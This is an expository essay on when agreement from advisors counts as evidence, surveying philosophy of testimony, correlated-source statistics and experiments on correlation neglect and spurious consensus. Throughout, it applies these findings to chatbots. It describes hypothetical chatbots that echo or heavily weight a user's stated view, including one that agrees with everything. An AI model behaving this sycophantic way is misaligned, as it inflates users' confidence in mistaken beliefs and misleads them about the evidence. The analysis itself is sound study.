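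Goldman's result also covers followers who sometimes disagree. If Y agrees with X 80 percent of the time whether H is true or false, the second factor is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A chatbot with an *s* of 0.6 that guesses at random the rest of the time (*a* = 0.5) would be one, since it would also agree 80 percent of the time either way. Neither its agreement nor its occasional objections would be evidence about H, though the objections might make it look independent.

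A second person's agreement adds evidence for a view only if that person is more likely to agree when the view is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may reach the belief without relying on the first, as when two eyewitnesses see the same event. Or the second person may hear the first person's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, find that they fail, and then agree. An advisor who already knows the user's view can therefore still provide evidence for it, if a false view would have been less likely to survive the advisor's scrutiny.

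### When a follower's agreement adds evidence

In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady rejects Goldman's principle that wholly dependent opinions add nothing. People often choose which source to follow, and their choice may be informative. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe his example of a weather forecaster whom many sensible people trust. These people may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters, having watched this one succeed for years. If they accept the forecast, that is some reason to think the forecaster is reliable, even though none of them has looked at a weather map.

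In a review of *What to Believe Now*, the book in which Coady develops the argument, Alexandra (2014) finds the argument persuasive for climate science. Scientists who accept a colleague's results without redoing the work are still well placed to recognise good work. But Alexandra rejects Coady's extension of the argument to rumours. Coady holds that a rumour generally becomes more credible as it spreads, because people tend to pass on only what they find plausible. If a group shares a false belief, its members will find rumours that fit that belief plausible and spread them whether or not they are true.

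Jennifer Lackey raised a related objection in 2013. She distinguished followers who assess the source's reliability and watch for contrary evidence from those who merely repeat what the source says. She argued that the first kind add support even when their belief rests completely on someone else's.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett replies with an example in which Chad copies Beth's answer to a logic problem on an exam. He proposes that Chad's answer adds nothing if an observer who knew Beth's answer could have predicted Chad's with certainty. But suppose Chad double-checks what he copies and has a 50 percent chance of catching a mistake. An observer could no longer be certain that he would agree, so his agreement is evidence. If he never objects to a correct answer, he always agrees when Beth is right and agrees half the time when she is wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. Agreement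 from a chatbot that checked the doctor's diagnosis this way would raise the doctor's confidence from 70 to 82 percent. That is higher than the 76 percent from the chatbot in the worked example, even though this chatbot always starts from the doctor's answer.

Barnett applies the same test to a version of Chad who never checks answers but considers whether Beth is good at logic before deciding whether to copy hers. An observer who doesn't know what he concluded can learn from his copying that he rated her highly, which supports her answer. The copied answer adds nothing if the observer already knows that he trusts her.

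Goldman is therefore right about followers who are certain to agree, but not about those who choose whom to follow, as Coady argues, or who check what they hear, as Lackey argues. Coady's argument gives little reason to count a chatbot's agreement. People who trust a forecaster have picked that forecaster over others, but a chatbot answers whoever is typing and may encourage believers and doubters alike. It may defer more to a user who claims to be a rheumatologist, but a rheumatologist already knows their own profession and learns nothing from this deference. Lackey's argument applies better, because some models check what users tell them. How much their agreement should count depends on how many of the user's errors they catch.

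### Several advisors at once

Opinions can be completely dependent even when nobody copies anyone else. Barnett imagines millions of people who determine the sex of a chicken by the same method, which is 90 percent reliable and which nobody ever misapplies. If they all say the chicken is male, an observer should be 90 percent sure that it is, the same as if only one of them had said so.

Most groups fall between this extreme and full independence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* advisors estimate a quantity with equal accuracy, and every pair of them has the same error correlation *r*. If one estimate has an error variance of *v*, the average of all *n* has a variance of *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. The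 average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the equivalent number of independent advisors:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

Suppose the manager who tells an AI that a project will take 8 weeks asks ten chatbots instead of one. Each weights the manager's figure at 70 percent and its own evidence at 30 percent. If these weights correctly reflect how accurate the two are, and the chatbots' own evidence is independent, the errors in any two of their estimates have a correlation of 0.7. A director who sees only the ten estimates has the equivalent of 10/(1 + 9 × 0.7), or about 1.4, independent ones.

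Asking more chatbots would barely help the director. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, which here is also about 1.4. The same limit appears in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) for experts who state probabilities.

For yes-or-no answers, *Bridging Dependence* (2026) relates the correlation between voters' answers to the probability that each voter follows an opinion leader. When the leader and followers are equally accurate, the correlation between two followers is the square of that probability. Two chatbots that each echo the same doctor 60 percent of the time would therefore have a correlation of 0.36, even if they had nothing else in common. This matters most to someone who does not know the source of the echo, such as a patient who hears that "several AIs" agreed with the doctor.

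A unanimous panel looks the same to the person asking whether it is right or wrong, and even modest correlations between advisers' errors make unanimous mistakes far more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers panels of 14 advisers that are each right 70 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in twenty million questions. In simulations with a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden variables that determined whether each adviser was right, all 14 were wrong about once in 2,000 questions. With a correlation of 0.5, they were all wrong about once in 66.

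*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) reports the same kind of limit in experiments where several AI agents extracted information from one noisy source. A prediction that assumed the agents' reading errors were independent failed with two or more agents. A prediction that allowed for correlated errors, with the correlation estimated from separate data, fitted the results at all six group sizes tested. Extra agents helped, but by smaller and smaller amounts, approaching a limit that depended on the source.

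Advisors can treat a colleague's opinion as useful information without letting it affect the advice they give. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén explains this by separating what experts believe from what they report. A doctor giving a second opinion can report only what the symptoms and test results suggest, even if the doctor privately gives the first doctor's diagnosis some weight.

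Dellsén also proves that this kind of independence makes agreement more informative. The proof compares two groups of experts whose members are individually just as likely to accept a claim, and who are equally likely to agree on it when it is true. If one group's opinions depend more on each other, its members will agree on the claim more often overall. The extra agreement must come from cases in which the claim is false, so a consensus in that group is weaker evidence.

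### What to do when the correlation is unknown

Often nobody has a usable estimate of *r* or *s*. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) consider a decision-maker who knows how reliable each source is by itself but not how the sources are correlated. They look for the strategy with the best guaranteed average payoff, whatever the correlation turns out to be. If there are two possible states of the world and two available actions, that strategy is to use only the most valuable source.

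In their example, half of a group of patients have Covid and half have flu. A treatment is worth 30 to a patient with Covid and −20 to one with flu. Coughs occur in 90 percent of Covid cases and 50 percent of flu cases, and fevers occur in 50 percent of Covid cases and 90 percent of flu cases. Treating everyone with a cough has an average value of ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient. Treating everyone without a fever gives ½(0.5 × 30 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.5. A rule that combined the two symptoms might do better than 8.5, but no such rule is guaranteed to, because nobody knows how often the symptoms occur together in each disease.

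If a doctor making a yes-or-no decision about treatment doesn't know how much two opinions depend on each other, having both guarantees no better result than having the better one alone. The doctor can still act when both opinions recommend the same thing, since de Oliveira and colleagues show that following a unanimous recommendation is robust when there are two possible states.

The result changes when there are more choices. If there is also a flu treatment with the payoffs reversed, the best strategy uses coughs to decide on the Covid treatment and fevers to decide on the flu treatment. This guarantees a payoff of 17, compared with 15 from using either symptom for both. With more than two states, several sources can again be useful, each for the part of the decision it suits best.

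The theorem also concerns a rule that the decision-maker fixes before seeing any evidence. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that this setup fits a standing guideline better than a decision about one patient whose results are already in. The rule is also very cautious, because it protects against correlations that the doctor may have good reason to rule out.

### Verdicts and reasons

These calculations use only whether the advisor agreed. Chatbots usually give reasons too, and a reason the user can check is useful even if the user's view prompted it. Suppose a user writes "15 percent of 840 is 126, right?" A chatbot that agrees with everything adds no evidence by answering "yes". But if it writes that 10 percent is 84, 5 percent is 42, and the two add up to 126, the user can see that the answer is correct, regardless of how likely the chatbot was to agree.

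Dellsén draws the same distinction between taking someone's word for a claim and being persuaded by evidence or arguments that one evaluates oneself. The value of a verdict depends on how the advisor reached it, but the user may be able to judge an argument without trusting the advisor, by checking whether its premises are true and support the conclusion. If the chatbot tells the manager that the 8-week plan leaves out a three-week safety review, the manager can look at the schedule. A source can also count without trust in the advisor, provided the user opens it and it supports the claim.

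An explanation does not help if the user cannot check it. A patient who reads three paragraphs on uric acid metabolism may be unable to tell whether they are correct, and then has only the chatbot's word, as with a plain "yes". An explanation also adds nothing if it only repeats the user's own evidence. The doctor already knew that the toe was hot and swollen when they arrived at 70 percent.

Checking each reason does not reveal what the chatbot left out. A model that favours the user's side can give four true points in support of gout and omit the one that suggests an infection. Each point still counts to the extent that it checks out, but the lack of opposing points is weak evidence that none exist. If the chatbot would have found four supporting points for any diagnosis the doctor proposed, finding four for gout is not evidence for gout. The points favour gout over an infection only to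 the extent that they fit gout better, and the doctor has to consider both diagnoses to judge that.

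## Do people notice when several opinions share one source?

The formulas for dependent advisors count ten opinions from one source as little more than one. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people make a similar adjustment, using human or computer sources rather than chatbots. Many people treat opinions that share information or errors as independent, which economists call *correlation neglect*. In some experiments, though, people allow for the shared source almost perfectly.

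### Estimates that contain the same number

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each gave an estimate that was noisy but right on average. In one task the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and one group saw those numbers. A second group saw A's 12 and the output of three more computers, called "intermediaries", which averaged A's estimate with B's, C's and D's respectively. This group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6.

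Both groups had the same information. Participants in the second group knew A's number, so they could undo each average. If 10.5 is the average of 12 and another number, that other number is 9. They should then have averaged the four original numbers, 12, 9, 10 and 0, and answered 7.75. Averaging the four numbers on the screen gives 9.88, because each of them includes A's number, which then gets 62.5 percent of the weight instead of 25 percent.

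The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, always in the direction of double-counting, even though participants had to work out correctly what the intermediaries would report in an example before they could begin. Enke and Zimmermann placed participants on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the plain average of the numbers shown. The median participant in the second group was at 0.68, which means giving A about half the weight. The error cost each person in that group about €2.70, almost half of what participants earned on average for accuracy.

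Most people were close to 0 (full correction) or close to 1 (no correction), with few in between, and those with higher school grades and test scores made the error less. A statistical model that sorted 94 participants into two types classed about 17 percent as nearly correct and 83 percent as strong neglecters, although answers in the larger group varied widely. Tripling the pay made people work longer on the tasks but left the median at 0.65. The median was only 0.24 when 46 other people did the same tasks after reading the instructions at their own pace, so the size of the error is less certain than its existence. *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019) shows that a second bias can hide the error, because people who neglect correlation may still not overvalue correlated signals if they also think that signals are more precise than they are.

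Double-counting made answers rise and fall with A's errors, but it did not push them up or down overall, because A's number was as likely to be too low as too high. In the task above, the container held 10 items, so the mistaken answer of 9.88 happened to be closer to that number than the correctly reasoned one. Such luck makes the error hard to learn from. When 144 people traded on the same overlapping information in a market and saw the true value after every round, the median was still 0.69.

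Participants could do the arithmetic. When the intermediaries multiplied the other computers' numbers by 1.5 instead of mixing in A's, people corrected for it almost perfectly. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries did and what that implied cut the median to 0.09. Working on the overlapping and separate versions of the task in turn cut it to 0.02. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people didn't understand that the overlap was a problem and that they could solve it by recovering the original numbers.

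The error also disappeared when there were only two computers and one intermediary. This is weak evidence that participants noticed the overlap, because the intermediary's report was already the correct answer and they could have simply copied it. When two more intermediaries passed on the same two computers' numbers in other forms, the median rose to 0.25, even though copying the first intermediary's report would still have been correct.

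### Why overlapping opinions look more certain

These participants gave estimates, not confidence ratings, but overlap also affects confidence because it makes opinions look more alike. The four original numbers in the example ranged from 0 to 12, but the range narrowed to 6 to 12 after the intermediaries mixed in A's number. Someone who judges certainty by how closely the numbers agree would feel more confident after seeing the second set, even though it contains no extra information.

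In three studies, Budescu and Yu (2007), in *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, varied how well the cues behind the advice predicted an event and how strongly those cues were correlated with each other. Their model predicted that the correlation would affect people's confidence, but it did not. Confidence depended on how predictable the event seemed, how much the advisors agreed and how confident the advisors said they were. Budescu and Yu attribute this to "system neglect", in which people respond to the signals in front of them and too little to the system that produced them. This explanation has limits, since the German participants had no trouble with a system that multiplied numbers by 1.5. In a comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, Ilan Yaniv similarly argues that when advisors are selected because their answers are close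 to the judge's own, people overrate the consensus and underrate independent opinions that conflict.

The harm from failing to notice a shared source depends on how people combine opinions. *To Bayes or Not to Bayes?* compares two methods, averaging the advisors' probabilities and applying Bayes' rule as if the advisors were conditionally independent. Suppose an event seems as likely as not, and two advisors each put it at 70 percent. Averaging gives 70 percent. Bayes' rule with independence multiplies the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = about 5.4, and gives 84 percent. If both advisors had read the same report, 70 percent would be right. So a person who averages avoids overconfidence even without noticing the shared report, but learns too little from two advisors who worked separately.

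### News that traces back to one expert

News readers face the same problem, but without numbers to work through. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave Americans invented articles about Japan's economy and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A baseline group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one.

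Five experiments, each with 240 participants, varied the topic and procedure. The table shows how many points the four articles added to agreement over the baseline.

| Experiment | Four separate sources | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| A Swedish tax policy, in student essays | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, after identifying the sources | 14 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, among people who had called separate sources more believable | 20 | 14 |
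| A bear on a school campus | 23 | 4 |

In the first four experiments, the difference between separate and shared sources was not statistically significant. Forgetting does not explain this, because participants could pick out the names they had read, and in the first experiment the result was the same among those who identified every name correctly.

Before the fourth experiment, Yousif and colleagues asked people to imagine reading several articles that mostly agreed. Half said the articles would be more believable if each cited its own source, 16 percent preferred a shared source and a third saw no difference. Yet even among those who preferred separate sources, confidence rose 14 points when one expert was cited four times, compared with 20 points when the experts were separate. The researchers concluded that people fail to apply a rule they accept. That may be too strong, because with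 only 79 participants in the two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real discount of 6 points. In the third experiment, dropping the most extreme fifth of ratings at each end similarly revealed a partial discount, and a replication found it again.

If four articles quoting one expert are worth no more than one such article, the 11 to 14 points in the first four rows are all unjustified. That is probably an upper limit, because a reader might suppose that four journalists who chose the same expert had checked that the expert was good. This is Coady's argument about the trusted weather forecaster. The student essays were meant to rule this out, since students can't vet an economic foundation and all the essays on the favoured side gave the same six facts. But a reader could still think that the students had picked the most persuasive source.

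In the bear experiment, people heavily discounted articles that shared a source. If four articles all rely on one student who says there was a bear, obviously only one person saw it. But an economic forecast has no single eyewitness, and a journalist who repeats it might have judged the argument independently.

### When people do allow for a shared source

Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018), in *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*, also used evidence that people could picture. An experimenter fills a bag from one of two urns. Five-sixths of the balls in one urn are red, and five-sixths of those in the other are blue. Three informants say that the bag came from the red urn, and then the participant sees a blue ball. If the informants sat in separate rooms and each saw a different ball, the evidence is probably three red balls against one blue, and the chance that the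 urn was red is 96 percent. If all three saw the same ball, the evidence is probably one red ball against one blue, and the chance is 50 percent. The 123 participants relied on the informants much less when the informants had all seen the same ball.

In another version each informant saw a different ball, but they spoke in turn and heard the earlier answers. The third informant should then say "red" whatever she saw, since two red balls outweigh her one, so her agreement adds no evidence. If the informants reason this way, the correct answer is 83 percent. Participants did not rate the red urn significantly lower than they had when the informants were in separate rooms. A second experiment, with 401 people and jars that were 90 percent one colour, gave the same result. The expected drop was fairly small, so the experiments may have been too weak to detect it.

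In the second experiment, hearing from more informants also increased trust when the evidence behind them was the same. When three informants had seen one shared ball, people who heard all three speak sided with them more than people who heard only the last. Some of this increase is reasonable if informants occasionally name the wrong urn, because three people are less likely than one to be wrong in this way. But even people who understood that there was only one ball may have given some weight to the number of informants.

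In Whalen and colleagues' third experiment, with 124 participants, the last informant now disagreed with the other two. Each urn also contained one special ball that would reveal which urn it was, so an informant who had heard two others and still contradicted them had probably drawn it. Participants sided with the majority less often when she had heard the others than when the informants sat in separate rooms. They understood that hearing the others made her disagreement stronger evidence. It remains unclear whether they would also discount her agreement because she had heard the others.

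Other studies that seem to conflict differ in what the shared source implied. Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy (2020), in *Social influence and informational independence*, compare the news experiments with a study by Mercier and Miton in which several friends criticise a restaurant. In one version, each friend says only that it isn't great, while in the other, each adds that Peter said it was disappointing. People gave the friends' opinions less weight when they all cited Peter. But Sulik and colleagues point out that mentioning Peter also suggests the friends had not eaten there, so people may have been discounting hearsay rather than the shared source.

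Their own experiment kept the kind of evidence constant. The 172 participants left after exclusions predicted the winner of a mayoral election in an invented town, saw the predictions of five cartoon residents, and then revised their own. The screen showed which television channel each resident was watching. Participants shifted their predictions towards the residents' by about the same amount whether four of the five watched one channel or no more than two watched the same one. It also made no difference whether the residents had chosen their channels or been assigned them at random, so participants were not simply treating a popular channel as trustworthy. An election is an awkward test case, however, because most residents expecting a candidate to lose may be evidence of how the town will vote, whichever channel they watched.

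Repeating a single source eventually stops raising people's confidence. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), 132 people read one social media post for genetically modified crops and one against, then nine more in favour, in batches of three. Every post in favour cited a new expert in one group and the same expert in the other. The first batch raised confidence by similar amounts in both groups. After that, confidence kept rising with new experts but levelled off when the expert was the same. A second experiment, with 146 people and repeated posts against the crops, had much the same result.

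So people gave one expert's first three repetitions about as much credit as they gave three new experts, and gave the next six almost none. This may overstate how well people notice repetition, because the researchers excluded anyone in the repeated-expert group who remembered more than two experts' names. That removed some of the people most likely to miss the repetition.

### Noticing the source and seeing why it matters

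Many participants knew that the opinions shared a source and still gave them too much weight. The students in Bonn passed a test on how the intermediaries worked, and readers of the Japanese articles remembered the repeated expert. People did better when the task also made the consequence of a shared source clear, either by tracing the opinions to one ball or one witness to a bear, or by giving a hint to consider what the averaging implied.

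Studies of online claims fit this pattern. Alister, Perfors and Ransom state the condition in the title of their paper, *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*. Connor Desai and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes found independent sources more persuasive only when the researchers strongly emphasised their independence. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* quotes Connor Desai on another remedy from that work, explaining how the original sources had used evidence to reach their conclusions.

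People also differ in how much weight they give to independent agreement, as they did in Bonn. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 real claims after reading posts from people who disagreed, agreed independently, or agreed by relying on shared sources. Almost everyone moved towards a consensus. But as Connor Desai and colleagues summarise the results, only 23 percent consistently gave more weight to an independent consensus, and this minority produced the small average effect of independence.

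Some of the others may have trusted the shared source because it was cited so often. In written answers from earlier studies, people often described a frequently cited source as especially credible for that reason. This reasoning cannot explain the results in Bonn, where the intermediaries were machines with fixed instructions, or the people who ignored the difference between chosen and randomly assigned television channels. Trust in a popular source probably explains part of the illusion in news stories, and failing to think about the overlap explains much of the rest.

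### When the shared source is the user

None of these experiments made the participant the shared source, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose the manager with the 8-week estimate gives it to three chatbots. From their own evidence alone, they would estimate 11, 12 and 13 weeks, but each reports the midpoint between its estimate and the manager's, which gives 9.5, 10 and 10.5. The manager's estimate now has the same role as computer A's. If the four original estimates of 8, 11, 12 and 13 weeks are equally good and their errors are independent, the best estimate is their average, 11 weeks. Averaging the four visible numbers gives 9.5, and a manager who double-counted as much as the median participant in Bonn would settle on about 10. The three replies are also closer to each other and to the manager's figure than the chatbots' original estimates were, so they are likely to make the manager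 more confident.

The manager's task is harder in one way, because chatbot users do not know how much weight their view received, while participants in Bonn knew that each intermediary gave A's number exactly half the weight. If a chatbot answers 10 weeks to someone who suggested 8, its own estimate could be 10 if it ignored the suggestion, 12 if it gave the suggestion half the weight, or 18 if it gave it 80 percent. Even a user who fully understands the problem cannot work out the chatbot's own estimate from its reply.

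In other ways the user has an advantage. The user typed the original opinion, so doesn't have to trace it back through four newspapers, and there is often only one chatbot, as in the two-computer version, where the error vanished. But the participants in that version had no attachment to computer A's number, whereas the manager's figure is the manager's own opinion. The user also can't treat the shared source as a sign of quality, because the chatbot did not choose its user.

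In the urn experiments, the informants who had heard earlier answers are the closest match to a chatbot that has been given the user's view. People gave these informants' agreement about as much weight as agreement from someone in a separate room, but took it seriously when one disagreed with what she had heard. A user who treats a chatbot the same way will respond well to its objections but give its agreement nearly the full weight of a second opinion.

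## Why does agreement raise confidence even when the advisor was chosen for agreeing?

Suppose a manager estimates that a project will take 8 weeks, asks a hundred colleagues for their estimates, and reads only the three closest to 8. The manager will find three people who say about 8 weeks, and that could happen even if most of the colleagues said 14. This agreement is like a chatbot's echo because the manager could expect it whether or not 8 weeks is right. Psychologists have run this experiment with human advisors, and participants became more confident even though they had been told they were seeing only the answers closest to their own.

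### Three opinions selected for being close

Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, asked people to estimate the calories in measured portions of food, such as a cup of yogurt. Participants rated their confidence in each estimate, saw three other people's estimates and could then revise their own. They then rated their confidence again and could bet on the revised answer. They earned a bonus for accuracy.

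Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence* quotes the text that appeared above the three opinions. On half the trials, the text said the estimates were picked at random from a pool of 100 made by earlier participants. On the other half, it said they were "those closest to your own initial opinion" in such a pool. Participants therefore knew on every trial how the experimenters had picked the opinions.

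Confidence rose after the selected opinions but not after the random ones. Participants also bet on their answers more often after selected opinions (58 percent) than after random ones (42 percent), so the extra confidence affected what they did as well as what they said. In a conference abstract on the same work, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2008) reported that the random opinions led to more accurate answers, which means people were more confident in their less accurate estimates.

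Opinions selected for being close to one's own carry very little information, because a pool of 100 usually contains a few people who made the same mistake. Suppose guesses of the calories in a bowl of rice follow a bell curve centred on the true figure, with a standard deviation of 100 calories. A participant who is exactly right can expect to find three of 100 guesses within about 4 calories of their own. A participant who is 200 calories too high, above about 98 percent of the pool, can still expect three within about 27. Very close selected opinions are therefore a faint sign of being near the middle of the crowd. But participants can use that sign only if they have some idea of how widely the whole pool varies, and three guesses within 27 calories would look like solid support to most people.

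Random opinions improve accuracy far more than selected ones. If the participant's first guess and three random opinions are equally good and their errors are independent, their average has half the typical error of one estimate. With selected opinions, the average barely differs from the first guess, so it is hardly more accurate. Confidence should therefore have risen more after the random opinions. The participants are partly excused because three scattered guesses can show that a question is harder than it seemed, which may cancel the reassurance of having more opinions to average. This might explain why random opinions did not raise confidence, but it does not explain why selected ones did.

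Yaniv and colleagues argue that people pay attention to whether opinions match and neglect how they came to match. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, in *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, add that the participants had no reason to suspect a conspiracy among the advisors. The advisors had indeed made honest estimates without knowing the participant's, but the selection alone was enough to produce the match, and the participants knew about it.

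### Consensus or closeness

The selected opinions were close both to each other and to the participant's own estimate. Yaniv and colleagues emphasised the consensus among the advisors, but their design could not separate that consensus from agreement with the participant.

Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity*, added a condition in which the advisors agreed with each other but gave advice far from the judge's first estimate. The judge's confidence depended mostly on how close the advice was to that estimate. Gains in accuracy depended instead on whether the advisors' opinions were interdependent, as Yaniv and colleagues had suggested.

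The extra confidence comes mainly from how close the advice is to one's own view rather than from consensus among advisors. Someone who consults only one chatbot sees no such consensus, but a single echo may still be enough to raise their confidence unduly.

The fitted curves from Schultze and colleagues' experiments on airline distances and calories imply that advice 5 percent away from a student's estimate raised confidence by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale for distances and about 1.3 for calories. They ran four more experiments, the largest with 98 people, and again found that closer advice raised confidence more.

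The students' answers, by contrast, moved towards the advice roughly in proportion to its distance from their initial estimates. Schultze and colleagues suggest that when advice is close enough to people's own estimates, they treat it as practically the same and see no reason to move, even though it reassures them.

*Returning advice taking to the wild* (Ache, 2017) cites a 2013 study by Moussaïd and colleagues that also found that people become more confident when advice matches their view. Ache argues that a leading theory of advice-taking cannot explain this. The theory holds that people favour their own view because they know their own reasons better than the advisor's. This could explain why people resist advice that differs from their view, but not why agreement makes them more confident.

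*A consistency account of advice taking* (2020) proposes that people respond to how much all the numbers in front of them vary, including their own, which would explain the effects of both consensus and closeness. The table illustrates this with invented advice to a judge who has guessed 300 calories.

| Advice | Three opinions | Standard deviation of the three | Standard deviation with the judge's 300 included |
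|---|---|---|---|
| Close and consistent | 290, 300, 310 | 8 | 7 |
| Far but consistent | 490, 500, 510 | 8 | 87 |
| Scattered | 200, 380, 460 | 109 | 96 |

The first two sets of advisors agree among themselves equally well. But once the judge's own number is included, the advice that is consistent but far from that number looks almost as inconsistent as the scattered advice. This fits Wanzel and colleagues' result, because agreement among advisors does little to raise a judge's confidence if the judge's own number is far from theirs. Three experiments varied distance and consensus separately, and their results supported the account, including patterns that neither factor could explain alone.

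If people judge by consistency, they can also become more confident by ignoring whatever is inconsistent. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, gave judges two, four or eight opinions. The judges tended to leave out the opinions furthest from their own and average the rest. A judge who does this unintentionally selects advisors for agreement, even if nobody chose them for it. In the scattered example above, dropping the 460 leaves 200, 300 and 380. The standard deviation falls from 96 to 74, and the average falls from 335 to 293, almost exactly the judge's first guess.

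Simply having an opinion beforehand also seems to raise confidence. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) compared people who could form their own calorie estimate before seeing other people's with a "blindfolded" group who could not. The blindfolded group was more accurate because they had no estimate of their own to favour, yet they were less confident than the other group in all three of the paper's studies.

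### Judging advisors by how often they agree

Agreement can also affect how much people trust the advisor next time. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people who aren't told the right answers judge an advisor's competence by tracking how often the advisor agrees with them, giving more weight to occasions when they were confident themselves.

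This is a sensible method if the advisor is independent. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the judge is right with probability *p* and the advisor with probability *a*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).

A judge who is right 70 percent of the time will agree with an 80-percent-accurate advisor on 62 percent of questions, but with a 60-percent-accurate advisor on only 54 percent. Over many questions, the judge can use agreement to tell which advisor is more accurate without learning any of the correct answers.

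Agreement is a better guide to an advisor's quality when the judge is confident with good reason. On questions where the judge has a 95 percent chance of being right, the better advisor agrees 77 percent of the time and the worse one 59 percent, a gap of 18 points. When the judge has only a 55 percent chance, the gap shrinks to 2 points. An advisor who disagrees with the judge's firm and well-founded beliefs is therefore probably a poor one, but disagreement about a near-guess is almost no evidence either way.

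In their first experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 people judge which of two boxes, shown for 160 milliseconds, contained more dots. They adjusted the difficulty until each person was right about 71 percent of the time. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, and could revise both after a virtual advisor gave its opinion. Some advisors were right 80 percent of the time and others 60 percent, and their answers did not depend on the participant's. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no such feedback.

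In both groups, advice from accurate advisors moved people's confidence further than advice from less accurate ones. Across the two groups combined, participants also rated accurate advisors as more competent, although the difference was not statistically significant among those without feedback. People can evidently learn something about an independent advisor from agreement alone.

The method fails when the advisor shares the judge's mistakes. If the judge is right at least half the time, no independent advisor will agree with the judge more often, in the long run, than one who is always right, and that advisor agrees only as often as the judge is right. If the doctor with the gout patient is right about 70 percent of diagnoses, a chatbot that agrees with 85 percent of them must be repeating the doctor's view or making some of the same errors. Someone who rates advisors by agreement would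 consider it the best available.

Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment tested this with 46 people and four advisors whose answers did depend on the participant's. They set each advisor's accuracy and agreement rate separately by controlling how often the advisor agreed when the participant was right and when the participant was wrong. The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule to their design for a participant who is right 70 percent of the time before hearing advice.

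| Advisor's accuracy | Overall agreement | Agreement when the participant is right | Agreement when the participant is wrong | Chance that the participant is right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 93% | 50% | 81% |
| 80% | 60% | 79% | 17% | 92% |
| 60% | 80% | 79% | 83% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 50% | 75% |

Agreement is most informative when it comes from the accurate advisor who agrees less often. Agreement from the inaccurate advisor who agrees often should make a participant very slightly less confident.

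Participants without feedback rated advisors who agreed with them more often as more competent, and the advisors' accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings. With feedback, accuracy had a larger effect than agreement, but participants still gave higher ratings to advisors who agreed more, even when those advisors were no more accurate than the others.

More worryingly, advisors who usually agreed influenced confidence more in both groups than advisors who often disagreed, both when they agreed and when they disagreed. By the table's figures for the two accurate advisors, agreement should raise confidence more when it comes from the one who disagrees more, to 92 percent rather than 81. The same habit would lead a chatbot user to trust the chatbot's agreement more the longer it goes without disagreeing, although a long run of agreement is a reason to trust that agreement less.

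People did not rely entirely on agreement. Even without feedback, accurate advisors influenced them somewhat more than inaccurate ones who agreed with them equally often, though the effect was at the edge of statistical significance in a group of only 23 people. This could be because people give agreement more weight when they are confident. If they tend to be less sure when they are wrong, an advisor who disagrees with their mistakes will mostly disagree when they are unsure, and so lose little trust.

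The third experiment tested the role of confidence more directly. All three advisors had the same accuracy and overall agreement rate. One agreed about 70 percent of the time regardless of how sure the participant was. A "bias-sharing" advisor agreed more often when the participant was confident, and an "anti-bias" advisor when the participant was unsure. If people weight agreement by their own confidence, those without feedback should favour the bias-sharing advisor. Pescetelli and Yeung report that when advice and judgement were correlated, trust differed between people with and without feedback as their theory predicted.

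They also simulated groups of people who learn whom to trust in this way, and these people formed lasting clusters with similar biases. A person can therefore end up surrounded by agreeing advisors without seeking them out, by trusting those who seem reliable.

### When the extra confidence is justified

The *confidence premium* is how much more confident people are after advice that matches their own view than after advice that does not. A large premium can be justified. In the gout example, if an independent advisor is right 80 percent of the time, the doctor should be 90 percent sure after agreement and 37 percent sure after disagreement, a premium of 53 percentage points.

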